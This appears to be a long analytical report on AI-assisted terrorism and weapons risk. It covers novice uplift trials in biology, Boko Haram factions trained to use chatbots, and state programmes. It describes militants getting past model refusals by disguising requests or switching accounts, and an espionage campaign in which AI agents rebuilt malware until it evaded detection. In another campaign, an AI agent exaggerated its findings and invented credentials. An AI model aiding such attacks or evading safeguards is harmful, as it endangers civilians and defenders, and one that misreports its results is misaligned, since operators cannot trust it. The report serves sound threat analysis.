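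Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, has a higher count of 30 cases, with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). At least a dozen of those deaths came from a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which Tech Against Terrorism linked to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose "in-house engineer" had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube. The total therefore isn't limited to deaths caused by self-recruited individuals. It also counts everyone who died in attacks where AI played some part, including those who would have died without it.

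The ICCT collection has the same limitation. To know whether AI mattered, one would have to know what each person would have done without it, and most of them could have used a search engine, a printed manual or a simpler weapon. As chatbots become part of everyday life, more attackers will have used them, even if AI makes no attack more likely. Police also now know to look for the transcripts, which can raise the number of recorded cases.

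Chatbots will often answer self-recruited individuals. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models questions based on real terrorist uses, and DW reports that 32 percent of the requests produced usable information. One leading product refused fewer than half of the requests outright, while some models refused nearly 90 percent, The National reports. Two open-weight models with their refusal training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of dangerous requests. The test was meant to measure what models add to an ordinary web search, but it graded answers and did not follow anyone who tried to act on them.

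### Novices in a real laboratory

Trials with human participants measure what AI adds more directly, because they include a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a working laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so filter refusals do not explain the results.

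The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Keeping the cells alive, assembling the DNA and producing the virus formed a core sequence that resembled making a virus from its genetic code. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

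Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, this gap was wider and statistically significant.

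After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, and just as uncertain, which does not support multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project.

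AI users did get further before they stopped. A higher proportion of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A determined person with years to work might turn such partial progress into success, which an eight-week trial could not detect.

The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. At the much lower rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

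For the argument from numbers, the internet group's result may be more worrying. Five of 76 beginners completed all three core tasks in two months without any AI. If bench work were the only obstacle, the share of capable people would be much greater than one in 10,000. But participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, did simplified DNA work and did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to arrange everything the organisers provided, then produce and deliver a weapon, the stages at which Aum's biological programme failed.

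### Novices at a computer

A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit. Its fourfold figure is the one that a different Zhang cites in his taxonomy of attackers. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve on a computer. Some were questions about viruses and laboratory troubleshooting, while others required programming or long written answers. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems and could switch between several AI models.

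The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate, but they still gave wrong answers most of the time. They outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four sets with results for both groups. Nearly 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

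This trial has weaknesses too. Its many answers came from a small number of people. Ten people, all without a scientific background, answered the short questions, alternating between AI and ordinary search. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming and long-form tasks, usually one task each.

AI did not improve scores on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Participants without AI averaged 0.582 and those with it 0.534, which the researchers treated as equivalent. Every participant had received the key paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants only had to interpret the method, not find it. If they are right, AI helps most with locating and selecting knowledge, and less once a beginner has the right document. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected this set.

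### Why the two trials disagree

The two results are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. A correct answer is enough on a test, but in a laboratory the novice must also recognise that the answer applies, carry it out with little practice and work out what went wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, compares the trials and suggests that AI may give novices substantially more help with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

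Test scores can therefore overstate the danger from an untrained person. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but it did not make them competent virologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to spot bad answers or ask good follow-up questions. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if some of the skill has to be learned by watching.

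*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the trial's transcripts, disputes part of this tacit-knowledge explanation. It examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose pieces that would fit together, a purely analytical step, before assembling them by hand. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the obstacle.

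Many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. The team checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent of the 56. The models had often given wrong advice, so their errors caused some of the failures that readers had blamed on poor manual skill. The 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants, in which case 41 percent overstates how well the others would have done with better advice.

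Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive, a higher share than its designers had expected.

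Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes supports the opposite conclusion. Unpredictable organisms troubled even trained scientists in those programmes, and Jia and colleagues agree that this sort of problem takes years to master. The dispute is therefore partly about which weapon an individual would attempt and how well it would have to work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published both rereadings and helped to run the computer-based trial, so the three do not amount to independent confirmation.

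### Trials with newer models

Newer models could change the laboratory result. Active Site ran its trial between June and August 2025, and participants had only brief access to two models released in its final weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their forecast is reasonable, but better advice on a computer has already failed once to improve laboratory results.

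The newest trial does not settle whether AI gives novices material uplift. The AI company Reflection tested an early version of its model Beam before release, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much Beam and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped novices. The participants wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work, and graders checked the plan for 14 elements that a workable one should contain. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the trial was small, had a significant outlier and did not produce a statistically significant result. Failing to find uplift in such a trial does not show that there is none. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show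 that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. METR points out that careful studies of this kind usually take longer than commercial release schedules allow. Until someone publishes results from a comparable trial with 2026 models, the best laboratory evidence about novices will concern systems that people have largely stopped using.

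Even a strongly positive result would not mean a proportional rise in attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if novices are only one source of it, or if those who succeed in the lab would still fail at later stages. The forecasters had also overestimated how many AI users would finish the core sequence in the original trial, predicting 27 percent.

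The participants in both trials were beginners, whereas the suspect in the anthrax case had spent his career working with the organism. Hong and colleagues note that trained researchers have worked successfully with AI, probably because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. A self-recruited individual with that background may therefore gain more from a model than the average novice, but there are far fewer such people.

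## Groups with a hierarchy and outside direction

A novice working alone has to think of the question, judge the model's answer and act on it, but a directed group can give these jobs to different people. Someone skilled at getting answers from chatbots can work beside a bomb-maker who notices when an answer is wrong, and fighters can test the result. The most detailed evidence that militants have organised themselves this way comes from Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026.

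Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network. The other, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), has jihadist contacts of its own.

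### How AI reached the fighters

In about 2023, not long after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP members to use AI, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The trainers had presumably experimented beforehand, because they could already teach people how to phrase requests and get past refusals. Their training spared ISWAP, a faction at war, much of the trial and error. CSIS cites reports that Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has also run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023.

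The trainers taught leaders first. One session brought together 30 to 50 commanders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) cites a former commander who remembered dozens of men gathered around a big screen while foreigners demonstrated chatbots. Members called these visitors "the white guys", meaning people with lighter skin than their own. Premium Times reports that they came from Libya, France and Arab countries, while Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* mentions Iraq, Afghanistan and North Africa. Former members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025. The trainers set up accounts, supplied laptops with encryption software and kept helping after they left.

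Both factions then created specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. But Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek article that draws on Al Jazeera's reporting, cites a former JAS commander who described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They put questions to the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other leaders. They also managed paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

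Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent the answer back down. Leaders restricted access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). This is one response to Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy. A small unit is easier to supervise than hundreds of fighters with their own accounts, but its laptops and payment records could expose it. The faction can, however, keep what it has learned even if one member dies or defects.

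Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI spreads between armed groups along the routes they have long used to share weapons skills, battlefield tactics and experience with drones. She thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, because the organisation runs its branches as a connected network and shares techniques among them. She infers this from how Islamic State normally operates, as her interviews cover only Nigeria.

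There is less evidence from elsewhere. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. Supporters of Islamic State also discuss on Telegram how to get the responses they want from chatbots, and some share the cost of subscriptions. But online supporters may not be under anyone's command, so their conversations are not evidence that an organisation has trained them.

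### What the units asked for

Former members said they had used AI tools before, during and after attacks. The tools they named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Before an attack, the units used AI to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. One former ISWAP commander said the main purposes were learning about guns and bombs, improving surveillance of the enemy and of the group's own camps, and turning ideas for attacks into workable plans. Other interviewees mentioned logistics, drones and keeping operations secret. During fighting, commanders asked AI for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they asked it what had gone wrong.

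Some requests would have looked harmless to an AI company. When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP's fighters could no longer ride straight in on motorcycles. A former member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film and had used AI to learn how to do it. According to eNCA, they practised repeatedly and jumped the trenches in the next attack.

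Another former fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, but learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. A former JAS commander said advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful.

Safeguards are supposed to stop requests about explosives. Former members said that models did sometimes refuse them, but described the refusals as manageable. Trained users disguised the purpose of a request, tried another model or moved to a different account. If this failed, they could ask the foreign trainers for help. A lone user can also try several chatbots, but is less likely to have an experienced adviser to call.

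Some of those interviewed were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Individual members can be open to something that their leaders have neither approved nor attempted. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that AI might make such weapons easier to develop, but that a group would still need materials that are often hard to obtain. Juelich nonetheless said she took the risk "very seriously".

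Focusing on weapons of mass destruction can draw attention away from the uses that former members described. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich called AI an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the same article, said her own research led her to a similar view. Such help can still contribute to mass deaths if an organisation is already fighting a war. ASIS International puts the conflict's death toll at about 43,000, although nobody has worked out how many of those deaths, if any, AI contributed to.

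### How reliable the accounts are

Published reports disagree about when Juelich held the interviews. Small Wars Journal gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Premium Times, which reviewed the 93-page study, and the Washington Examiner, which spoke to Juelich, both give 2025 to 2026. Chow wrote in July 2026 that Juelich had done the interviews over the past year. The later dates are more credible, and Small Wars Journal has probably confused the interviews with the events that interviewees described. eNCA dates those events to 2023 and 2024, with one person able to describe AI use in 2025. France 24 may have made a similar mistake in placing the most recent interviews in mid-2025, because Chow gives that date for the latest reported use of AI.

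The study is recent, but the models it covers were at least a year old when it appeared. AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved considerably since 2024, according to ASIS International. Juelich did not assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. Newer models may refuse more often, but they can also give better advice when they answer.

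No independent evidence confirms the accounts. Premium Times found that the study contained no forensic evidence, platform records or technical data connecting Boko Haram to the products its former members named. Juelich acknowledged that she could not corroborate several claims, because the group is secretive and its active members are hard to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic described their rules and safeguards to the Washington Examiner, but those descriptions do not show whether the group used their models.

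The fifty-seven interviews are also weaker evidence than fifty-seven independent accounts would be, because Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average. Several interviewees may have attended the same training sessions and talked about them since. Most fighters could not use the tools themselves, so some may have known only what a commander told them about AI's advice. Former members may also exaggerate how advanced their old organisation was, or misremember which ideas came from a chatbot.

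The accounts are also worth taking seriously because former members of both factions described specialist units, even though the factions are rivals and received training through different contacts. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her gain people's trust and should have helped her notice implausible stories. Hersman seems right that the study is imperfect by itself but could be very valuable alongside other intelligence.

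The evidence that the factions adopted AI is stronger than the evidence that AI improved their attacks. Juelich had no comparison group, such as similar ISWAP units that planned attacks without AI. A commander who has lost 60 of 200 men has good reason to try smaller units even without advice from a chatbot. ISWAP also had considerable military experience. allAfrica's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble* describes how the group overpowered military bases using drones, feint attacks and night assaults on foot. AI may have contributed to these tactics, but experienced commanders could have developed them without it.

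According to HSToday, Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. That is hard to reconcile with a passage ASIS International quotes from the study, which credits a combination of improvements with enabling "coordinated multi-site drone attacks". The more modest position reported by HSToday fits the evidence better.

### Cautious organisations and cheap tools

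Most researchers had expected slower adoption. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. According to its abstract, *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* finds that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves groups' ability to carry out operations. Researchers had relied heavily on what militants leave online, where propaganda is much easier to find than a militant's question to an AI model about a faulty rifle. Juelich's interviews could therefore uncover uses that earlier work had missed.

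CSIS gives several reasons why terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology. Experiments cost money and can kill the people who carry them out. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce supplies and embarrasses the organisation. Extensive testing also gives intelligence services more chances to discover or infiltrate the group. Guns and familiar bombs are more reliable. Few members are scientists or engineers who could make full use of advanced tools.

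These reasons apply much less to a chatbot subscription than to an unfamiliar weapon. Commanders can try a chatbot for a few weeks, compare its answers with what they already know and give it up if it proves useless. CSIS itself expects groups to rely on commercial products that others have already tested, and cites Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based organisation that used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023. ISWAP followed this pattern when it applied a widely available AI product to familiar forms of attack.

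The two views still differ over the speed of adoption. Juelich told AFP, in the interview that eNCA carried, that it had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic" than expected. CSIS expects gradual, cumulative change among terrorist groups in general. ISWAP had unusual advantages, including foreign trainers, territory and years of experience in adopting new methods, so its example shows what a well-connected group can do, but not how quickly a typical group will follow.

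AI could also weaken one of the reasons for caution. Klein says it lets groups do "trial and error without necessarily having to try". A former fighter made the same point to Juelich: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If a model can identify a bad idea before anyone builds it, the group can run fewer risky tests. But the fighters who wanted to jump trenches still had to practise, and a model's answer about explosives can sound certain and be wrong. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) summarises Klein as saying that AI makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism.

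### Weapons engineering still needs a testing ground

AI companies have the platform records that Juelich lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Conventional weapons development is one of its seven categories of misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

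A companion post, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), goes further, reporting that real actors have successfully used models for the kind of weapons software its researchers tested. A provider's records of requests and answers are more reliable evidence of this than interviewees' memories. But those records may not show whether anyone built the weapon, whether it worked or who ended up using it.

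The researchers tested how well models could write software to guide a drone to a vehicle in a simulation. A model had 12 launches in each trial and could revise its code after each one. Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked vehicle in 80 percent of launches. Across nine settings of varying difficulty, it hit the target in 20 percent of 540 launches, and no model consistently coped with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, succeeded in 1.6 percent. In this test, a group relying on a model that no provider can monitor would have had much worse results.

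These were simulations, and Anthropic says there is no substitute for testing hardware when a weapon has to work on a battlefield. It also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. An organisation is better placed than an individual to overcome these limits. A group with remote territory may be able to test prototype attack drones, damage several and try again, while a person in a flat would struggle to fly them every week without being reported.

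### Why a group may gain more than one person

A group's biggest advantage may be that it can use the same advice many times. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises an attack's chance of success from 40 to 44 percent. A faction that carries out 100 attacks a year can then expect four more successes. It would take 100 individuals attacking once each to produce the same increase. CSIS similarly warns that small improvements still matter if a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

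The group is also more likely to benefit from each answer. An AI unit with engineers and bomb-makers is probably better at spotting bad advice than the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were. But its expertise is in conventional weapons, and an experienced bomb-maker may know as little about virology as the undergraduates in the trial.

Many individuals can afford an AI subscription, so a group's money matters more when a project needs vehicles, workshops, spare parts and people who can work on it full time. Outside connections may matter more than money. The earlier research by Asal and colleagues found that insurgent organisations with more allies were more likely to engage in CBRN activity, and ISWAP's AI training shows one way allies can pass on skills.

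These advantages shrink where an attack needs no territory or materials. Anthropic's investigators found that several financially motivated individuals, and a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, had each sustained cyber campaigns against multiple victims. The investigators judge that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. AI may therefore help a capable individual catch up with an organisation in hacking, but it may help the organisation more with physical weapons.

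### What holds leaders back

Leaders of directed groups usually have goals that a catastrophic attack could put at risk. CSIS argues that even groups that try to kill many civilians often seek political or symbolic effects, and that most have shown limited interest in biological weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to harm in large numbers. Disease and poison are especially hard to confine to an enemy, so leaders who want to govern a population have reason to avoid them.

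This restraint may be weaker for Boko Haram than for many other groups. Its insurgency has displaced more than two million people and devastated the region where it fights, according to Premium Times, so concern for local people has not prevented mass violence. Its leaders may still fear losing fighters or territory, but it is uncertain whether that fear would outweigh an opportunity to use a far more destructive weapon. Some former members' openness to using such a weapon is a reason not to assume that it would.

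Outside direction can restrain a group or push it towards worse attacks. A parent body can withhold money and training from a faction whose plans threaten the wider movement, but it can also send specialists to help. CSIS notes that a state-sponsored group with advanced AI might develop abilities that its sponsor did not anticipate or want. ISWAP's outside support came from Islamic State, which has no relations with other governments to protect.

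The risk of infiltration is a more practical restraint. Foreign trainers have to travel, and a session for 40 people creates 40 possible informants. If each had a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, as in the earlier illustration, the session would stay secret only 13 percent of the time. Secrecy may have mattered less in ISWAP's camps, because an informant can stop a session only if the army can reach it. Territory would give less protection to a group making a mass-casualty weapon, which might have to buy unusual materials abroad or send attackers into another country.

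CSIS thinks the greater danger of mass-casualty attacks comes from nihilistic individuals, cults and others who want widespread death more than political change. Such people have no constituents to lose. A lone individual has the motive without an organisation's resources, while Aum Shinrikyo had both and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. An established insurgency could become similarly dangerous if its leaders lost hope of governing anyone, or if a breakaway faction kept the specialists and equipment but abandoned the political aims.

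## State programmes

Only governments have run biological weapons programmes that worked on a large scale. Japan's army spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and the United States made and stockpiled biological weapons until President Nixon ended its programme in 1969. Aum Shinrikyo had more money than most militant groups but never made a biological weapon that worked.

There are two main reasons for ranking states first. A government can employ scientists for whole careers, build remote test sites and repeat a failed experiment for years. A company can also ban an individual or a militia from its hosted models, but a government may be able to train its own model or steal one.

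The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the heuristic that threat equals intent multiplied by capability. Governments clearly have the greatest capability, so the case for ranking them lower depends mostly on intent. If a government were a thousand times as capable as an individual but a thousandth as willing to attack, the two would pose the same threat.

### The Soviet programme

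The Soviet military researched biological weapons from the 1920s until the early 1990s. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on weapons behind a civilian pharmaceutical front. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had factories designed to make anthrax by the tonne.

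Most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic, which uses the programme as a historical parallel to its own cases of ambiguous research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only when they were promoted into an inner circle. Aum kept its ordinary members ignorant in much the same way, but Biopreparat also had the state's security services to protect it. Western governments did not learn the Soviet programme's scale until another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

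In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and that animals had died further along the same line. President Boris Yeltsin had already acknowledged that the military was responsible. A 1971 smallpox outbreak that killed three people in Aralsk may have come from a weapons test, although researchers dispute this.

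Both sides of the argument over how to rank malicious actors can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. It shows that a government can run an enormous illegal programme for decades without other governments understanding what it is doing. But nobody has shown that the Soviet Union ever used the weapons in a mass attack, and the deaths at Sverdlovsk came from an accidental leak.

### Which governments may have programmes now

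The U.S. State Department's annual *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (April 2025) reviews whether governments, including the U.S. government, keep their arms-control commitments. Its clearest accusation is against North Korea. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the review's assessment that the country has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, and adds that it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The 2024 edition of the review also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

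The department is more cautious about China and Iran. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and was using AI in the work. It also reported research in Iran that raised concerns about its compliance with the treaty. Research with potential military applications can be defensive, so these findings are weaker than an accusation of running an offensive programme.

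Accused governments object that the public reports contain little evidence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* covers an earlier edition, which the Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed in 2021 as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. Russia would probably deny a secret programme whether it had one or not. But American intelligence has been badly wrong before. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it mistakenly believed that Saddam Hussein still had biological weapons. Western governments had earlier made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union.

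Inspections could reduce both kinds of error, but the treaty has no system for verifying compliance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that this weakens detection and deterrence. It describes AI as a promising way to check whether governments comply, but warns that the same algorithms could help a government evade the checks.

### Why governments hold back

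A government that carries out a mass attack risks retaliation, which a lone attacker who expects to die does not have to weigh. Suppose the government would gain *G* from the attack and would lose *R* to retaliation if the victim identified it, which happens with probability *p*. The attack is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *R*. If the loss would be 50 times the gain, the chance of identification must be below 2 percent.

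Deterrence is therefore weaker when leaders believe they can hide their responsibility. Anthropic notes that some diseases already circulate naturally, so a deliberate release could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. States also use contractors, volunteers and commercially available tools so that they can plausibly deny involvement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

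AI could make it even harder to identify who is behind a cyber operation. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of government involvement. Anthropic says this is no longer reliable because individuals can now run sophisticated operations with AI. A government could also mistakenly blame an innocent enemy and retaliate. The Federation adds that governments find it hard to judge each other's AI abilities from outside, and may assume the worst in a crisis.

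Leaders also have to consider the risk to their own people. A contagious disease can cross back over the border, and a government that vaccinated its whole population in advance might reveal its plan. This risk is much lower with anthrax, which does not spread easily between people, and with chemical weapons. Leaders also do not always want to protect everyone they govern. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed as many as 5,000 people, hundreds of times more than Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. In 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, which denied it.

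These attacks suggest that governments hold back mainly when they fear a powerful enemy. In 1988 the Iraqi government thought retaliation was unlikely because its victims had no comparable weapons. By 1991 it also had biological weapons, but it did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove its army out of Kuwait.

### Accidents, proxies and failing regimes

The threat of retaliation can influence a government's decision to attack, but it doesn't prevent laboratory accidents such as a filter failure. A government that never intends to use a weapon can therefore still cause a disaster with it. As a hypothetical example, if each of 20 laboratories had a 1 percent chance of a serious leak every year, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years would be 1 − 0.99^400, or 98 percent. If AI allows a programme to start more projects, it may also increase the number of experiments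 in which something can go wrong.

An anthrax leak can kill the people downwind, but a leak of a disease that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic. The argument for ranking states first is therefore strongest for programmes that work on contagious diseases. It also applies to accidents in peaceful research, so it is partly an argument about laboratory safety rather than deliberate misuse.

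A government can also attack through a proxy, but if it hands over a biological weapon, it loses control over when and where the weapon is used. The proxy might also keep some of the material or reveal who supplied it. This fits the finding by Asal and colleagues that state sponsorship barely changed an insurgent organisation's probability of CBRN activity. Governments lose less by passing on software or advice. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the most serious AI threats come from interactions between different actors, as capabilities developed by states spread to others through global markets. If so, some of the risk from militant groups originates with governments.

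The Institute for National Strategic Studies points out that the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty between states. It therefore doesn't directly bind non-state actors, a gap that a 2004 UN Security Council resolution partly fills by requiring every government to stop them from developing or acquiring biological weapons. A government that can't control its own territory may be unable to comply.

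When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced poverty, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. No known mass-casualty attack has used material from the Soviet programme. That is encouraging, but it is partly due to foreign help that a more hostile collapsing state might refuse.

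Leaders who are about to lose power might also have less to fear from retaliation (a smaller *R* in the earlier formula) if they expect to die or go to prison anyway. Yet Nazi Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agent and did not use it on the battlefield, even in the last months of the war. That is only one case, and another desperate government might not show the same restraint, particularly if a few loyal officers can launch an attack without a functioning army.

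### Two espionage campaigns

Governments have already used commercial AI models in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign it called GTG-1002, in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of these organisations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the victims included government and critical-infrastructure bodies in several countries.

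The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary tools for testing computer security. The agent searched for weaknesses, ran commands, moved through networks and decided which data to collect. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. But Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented login details, so people had to check its results.

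Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But its November report included little technical evidence that outsiders could use to test this conclusion, so readers have to rely heavily on the company's judgement.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other malicious users among 832 banned accounts. It was the most dangerous actor they had observed, with a risk score of 100 out of 100. The score measures how concerning a case is, so 100 doesn't mean that an attack is certain to succeed. GTG-1002 used 30 hacking techniques, more than the median user's 16 but about as many as dozens of users with medium scores. It stood out because it linked these techniques so that the AI could carry out an operation largely unaided.

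The second campaign, GTG-20006, appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. The operators were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

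AI helped at every stage of the GTG-20006 campaign, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual use was maintaining the campaign's malware. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but this system could greatly reduce the delay.

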